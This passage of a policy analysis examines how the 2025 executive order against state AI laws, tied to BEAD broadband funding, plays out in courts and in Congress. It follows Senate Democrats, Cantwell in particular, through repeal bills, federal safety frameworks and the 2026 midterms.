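The funding provisions, which Bullock considers the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation, are also the hardest to assess. Congress set a formula for dividing BEAD money among the states and did not mention AI. The order's rationale for linking the two is that fragmented AI rules threaten broadband projects and the AI applications that depend on fast networks. But a transparency rule for AI developers seems unlikely to prevent broadband construction.

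States that lost money could argue that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the BEAD statute. They could also rely on the Spending Clause, which lets Congress attach conditions to federal grants. The Supreme Court requires those conditions to be clear, related to the program's purpose and not coercive. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled on both kinds of grounds against the Transportation Department, which had made transport grants conditional on states helping to enforce immigration law. The court also found that condition arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions.

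BEAD decisions are harder to challenge in court than decisions about those grants were. The program's statute exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act. In suits brought under the statute, a court can overturn a decision only for something like corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would have to persuade a judge that this limit doesn't apply to claims that the agency exceeded its authority, and courts rarely accept such arguments. Bullock thinks the states would have at least a decent chance, but their challenge could fail even if Commerce lacks the authority.

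The order's provision on other grants covers far more money. The federal government gives state and local governments about $1 trillion a year, and more than a quarter of it is discretionary. The legal answer varies by program, because some statutes let the agency choose grant recipients almost freely and others do not.

The Commerce Department missed its March deadline for the BEAD notice. On 30 June Arielle Roth, who runs the department's telecommunications agency, told a House subcommittee that "no final decision" had been made, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, objected that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI".

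On 3 September the agency invited states to propose more broadband construction with some of the leftover money. It postponed the rules on other uses, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026), which mentions no AI condition on the new round. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that senators of both parties were still asking for those rules on 30 September. The agency does not appear to have issued a notice on AI laws since, so the states have had no formal decision to challenge, but they have not had the money either.

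A dispute over net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, suggests how a fight over AI conditions might go. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California accepted $1.4 billion in BEAD money while promising to stand by its net neutrality laws, which the program's terms forbid. The state told the Commerce Department in a letter that the terms were vague and did not override its laws. The administration gave the letter little weight, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). A state can evidently take the money and dispute the condition, but it risks a fight over whether it must repay the money.

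Poorer states may not want to take that risk. During the fight over the moratorium, the commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry argued that small conservative states with large rural populations needed BEAD money, while California and New York could afford to refuse it and keep their laws. The pattern since then is at least consistent with their argument. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) names California, New York and Illinois, all large and Democratic-led, as states that have enacted oversight laws for the most advanced models. But party politics could explain that just as well as money. State regulation of AI also expanded overall in 2026, with interest from both parties, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a summary of a technology trade group's report.

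## How Commerce Democrats divided between repeal and a federal law

Lawsuits over the order could take years. Congress could settle the matter sooner by canceling the order or passing its own AI law, and Democrats on the Commerce Committee tried both. Seven backed at least one of two bills to stop the order. Cantwell was not an original backer of either and worked on a federal standard instead.

### Two bills to stop the order

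Markey and Elizabeth Warren, the other senator from Massachusetts, wrote a letter opposing the order in November 2025, before Trump signed it. In December, Markey introduced the States' Right to Regulate AI Act (S. 3557), which would bar the administration from spending federal money to carry out the order. Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order* lists ten cosponsors, including two other Commerce Democrats, Amy Klobuchar and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico.

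Brian Schatz of Hawaii followed on 26 March 2026 with S. 4216, the U.S. Senate's *GUARDRAILS Act* (2026). Its one substantive sentence would leave the order with "no force or effect" and cut off funding for it. The original cosponsors included the Commerce Democrats Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware, Andy Kim of New Jersey and Tammy Duckworth of Illinois.

Neither bill had much chance in a Republican Senate. Many Republicans agreed that states should be able to regulate AI while there was no federal standard, but Axios thought them unlikely to support a Democratic attack on the order. Schatz's bill went to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Cruz, who supported the order. Trump could also veto any bill that passed. Markey tried to make a veto harder by filing his bill as an amendment to a package of spending bills, since vetoing the package would put agencies' funding at risk. In March, he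 was still asking Congress to pass his bill.

Repeal would also achieve less than it seems to, because the Justice Department could sue a state without the order. Schatz's bill would end the order's instructions to list onerous state laws and tie broadband money to them, but agencies could still try something similar on their own authority.

A senator could support both repeal and a federal standard, because canceling the order would set no rules for AI. Klobuchar cosponsored Markey's bill and later negotiated with Cruz over a national law. Cantwell's absence from the two original lists is therefore not evidence that she had come to accept the order.

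### Cantwell's work with Todd Young

Cantwell's Republican partner in early 2026 was Todd Young of Indiana. At the January event where she spoke of balancing a federal standard with states' consumer laws, Young told Nextgov/FCW that he too favored a standard but that it might have to "accommodate narrow areas of state concern". He cited the deepfake laws in a handful of states.

Cantwell had named deepfakes in her December statement, so she and Young could probably have agreed to spare state deepfake laws. But "consumer laws" is a much wider category that could include Utah's rule that businesses disclose their use of generative AI, or even California's law on training data. Young was describing a uniform national rule with a few exceptions, and Cantwell did not say which state laws she would give up.

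Young also argued that companies will keep investing in AI only if they have "certainty about what the future looks like". This is a good reason for Congress to settle the question, but Congress could provide that certainty without displacing every state law, by passing a statute that clearly divides AI regulation between the federal government and the states.

The Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952), which Cantwell and Young introduced with John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, avoided the problem. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*, it would give a legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center would work with companies on voluntary AI standards. The bill would also set up testing programs with the national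 laboratories and offer prizes for research.

None of the five parts listed in the press release concerns state law. State laws are unlikely to conflict with voluntary standards, so the sponsors could put off the argument about preemption. That helps to explain why the technology trade group TechNet and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, both praised the bill. But it would not have given companies a single set of rules or protected consumers in a state that lost its AI law.

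### The White House framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative recommendation that the order called for, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*. The consulting firm ML Strategies quotes the recommendation's main demand, that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". States would keep some generally applicable laws and control over their own procurement and infrastructure. Morgan Lewis' *Prepping for White House's Proposed AI Framework* adds that the White House advised against a new federal regulator and preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards.

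Much depends on what counts as "development". California's law on training data regulates development on almost any reading, while a law against spreading deepfakes regulates what people do with a finished tool. Colorado's act, which was still law in March, applied to both developers and users. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a broadly worded ban could make that act and California's rules on automated decisions unenforceable, but the result would depend on Congress's wording.

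The day the framework came out, Markey urged Congress to reject "Trump's offensive proposal" and pass Markey's bill (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Cantwell responded a week later and was much milder. She told AI & Tech Brief that the framework "identifies key areas to address" and that she was "committed to developing a federal standard that works". Her remarks appeared the day after Schatz introduced his repeal bill and several weeks after she met Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office.

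The newsletter called her statement the first credible sign that bipartisan negotiations were possible. It also noted that she had not endorsed any of the framework's provisions. The remarks it quoted do not mention state laws.

Cantwell's attitude mattered because Republicans held only 53 Senate seats and needed 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so at least seven Democrats had to join them. In return for their votes, Democrats could ask for binding duties on AI companies, for example, or a longer list of state laws that would survive. But they could not pass a law of their own, and Republicans could reach 60 votes with any seven Democrats, whether or not Cantwell was one of them.

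### The talks between Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune

By September, Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, were negotiating with Klobuchar. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that warnings from a resigning Anthropic researcher had "jolted awake" some lawmakers, and that sources saw the three senators' bill as the only one with a chance before 2027. Cruz said the bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats".

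The senators did not publish the draft, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on it, based on interviews with Senate aides and others close to the talks. The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

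Without the bill's text, it is hard to say how many state laws it would displace. If it displaced only state rules on catastrophic risk, it would mainly affect the laws on advanced models in states such as California and New York, and laws on deepfakes and companion chatbots would remain. If it displaced state AI laws in general, consumers would lose those protections in exchange for a federal law about biological and nuclear threats. Cantwell's December 2025 complaint that the executive order left consumers "without any protection" would describe that outcome much better than it described the order.

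The reported draft was much stricter on companies than the White House framework, which favored industry-led standards. Democrats' leverage is probably one reason, though the safety warnings had also changed attitudes in Congress.

Cantwell was not part of Thune's negotiations, although she had been the Democrats' lead negotiator on AI in 2025. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that on 9 September she raised concerns on X about the Senate's efforts, and describes the wider dispute as one over how far a safety law should go. Klobuchar's condition was that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models. According to Stan, the main fight was over who would run the safety tests. The publicly reported disagreement was therefore mostly about how to regulate AI companies, and much less about what would happen to the states.

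Cruz had already canceled a committee markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. By 29 September the talks had stalled, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz told them. He said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress. The only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

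### Cantwell's own framework

Cantwell published her alternative on 7 October, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). It sets out six principles but has no legislative text. The Daily Chronicle's *Cantwell unveils AI safety framework as Congress stalls ahead of election* (2026) reported that she was counting on growing public anxiety and calls from parts of the industry to get Congress to act.

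Cantwell's bill with Young had asked NIST for voluntary standards. She now wanted NIST to write enforceable ones for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, including through cyberattacks, biological or nuclear weapons, and loss of human control. A company could not release a covered model until an independent audit had confirmed that it met the standards. The draft that Reuters described would instead let companies release models unless the government stepped in.

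Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and developers would have to report safety incidents. A committee aide told Roll Call that the penalties were still to be negotiated but could be civil or criminal (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The aide also said the principles might become more than one bill, and that the aim was to make them bipartisan.

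Such a system would need a much larger staff. When the bill with Young came out, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association said that NIST lacked the resources of its counterparts abroad, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had ten times the staff and funding. If NIST could not keep up with the industry, an audit requirement could delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

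None of the six principles is specifically about state laws. Roll Call mentions state governments only as recipients of federal help in protecting critical infrastructure. It also reports that Cruz wanted any federal standard to "address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

Londono, writing for the Cato Institute two days later, argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it was "a unifying, preemptive statute". Without preemption, a company that had passed a federal audit might still have to comply with California and New York laws, and Cantwell's law would have added to its obligations without removing any.

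That is a serious objection to a federal law on the most advanced models, because a few states already regulate the same companies for the same dangers. It is much weaker against the state laws that Cantwell usually defends. Developers would save little if Congress preempted Washington's law on fabricated sexual images, because that law is not aimed at them.

A federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. Congress could set a ceiling for catastrophic risks and a floor for consumer protection. That would give AI developers one set of safety rules and leave most of Cantwell's examples in place, and it would be close to what Young described in January. Laws like Colorado's original act would be difficult cases, because Cantwell's framework also calls for human oversight of "consequential" uses of AI, which was roughly that act's subject.

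If Cantwell's eventual bill did not mention state laws, it could still override some of them, because courts can find that a federal statute preempts a conflicting state law even without a preemption clause. If a model passed its federal audit and a state still prohibited its release, the developer could argue that the state was obstructing a federal system for deciding which models are safe. To be sure of keeping state laws in force, Congress would have to protect them explicitly.

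### After the midterms

According to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control on 3 January 2027. With 56 Senate seats, they will need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Markey's and Schatz's bills will expire with the old Congress unless they pass first. A new repeal bill would also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

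Opponents of the order will be well represented in the party's Senate leadership. The Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026) lists 15 senators, including Chuck Schumer. Eight sponsored or cosponsored one of the two bills when it was introduced. Schatz will be the whip, who rounds up votes for the party, and Luján and Blunt Rochester also have posts.

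Cantwell is the obvious candidate to chair the Commerce Committee because she is its senior Democrat and has chaired it before, though the party does not appear to have confirmed her yet. The majority party chooses chairs through seniority, party rules and internal votes, and Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate* notes that seniority has historically counted most. The committee may have to share responsibility for AI legislation. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported on 20 November that Senate Democrats were debating how best to legislate on AI, and that one senator wanted a special committee for it.

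The chair decides which bills the committee takes up and can question the Commerce Department, which the committee oversees. Cantwell could ask why the department has not published its list of onerous state laws, or what it plans to do with the leftover broadband money. Under the committee's current rules, the chair generally needs the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote to issue a subpoena. Democrats should be able to win that vote, and Trump could not veto it.

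Passing a federal standard will be harder. Cruz and the White House both want one that displaces state laws, so a bill with mandatory safety standards will likely have to include some preemption. Cantwell has not said how much preemption she would accept.
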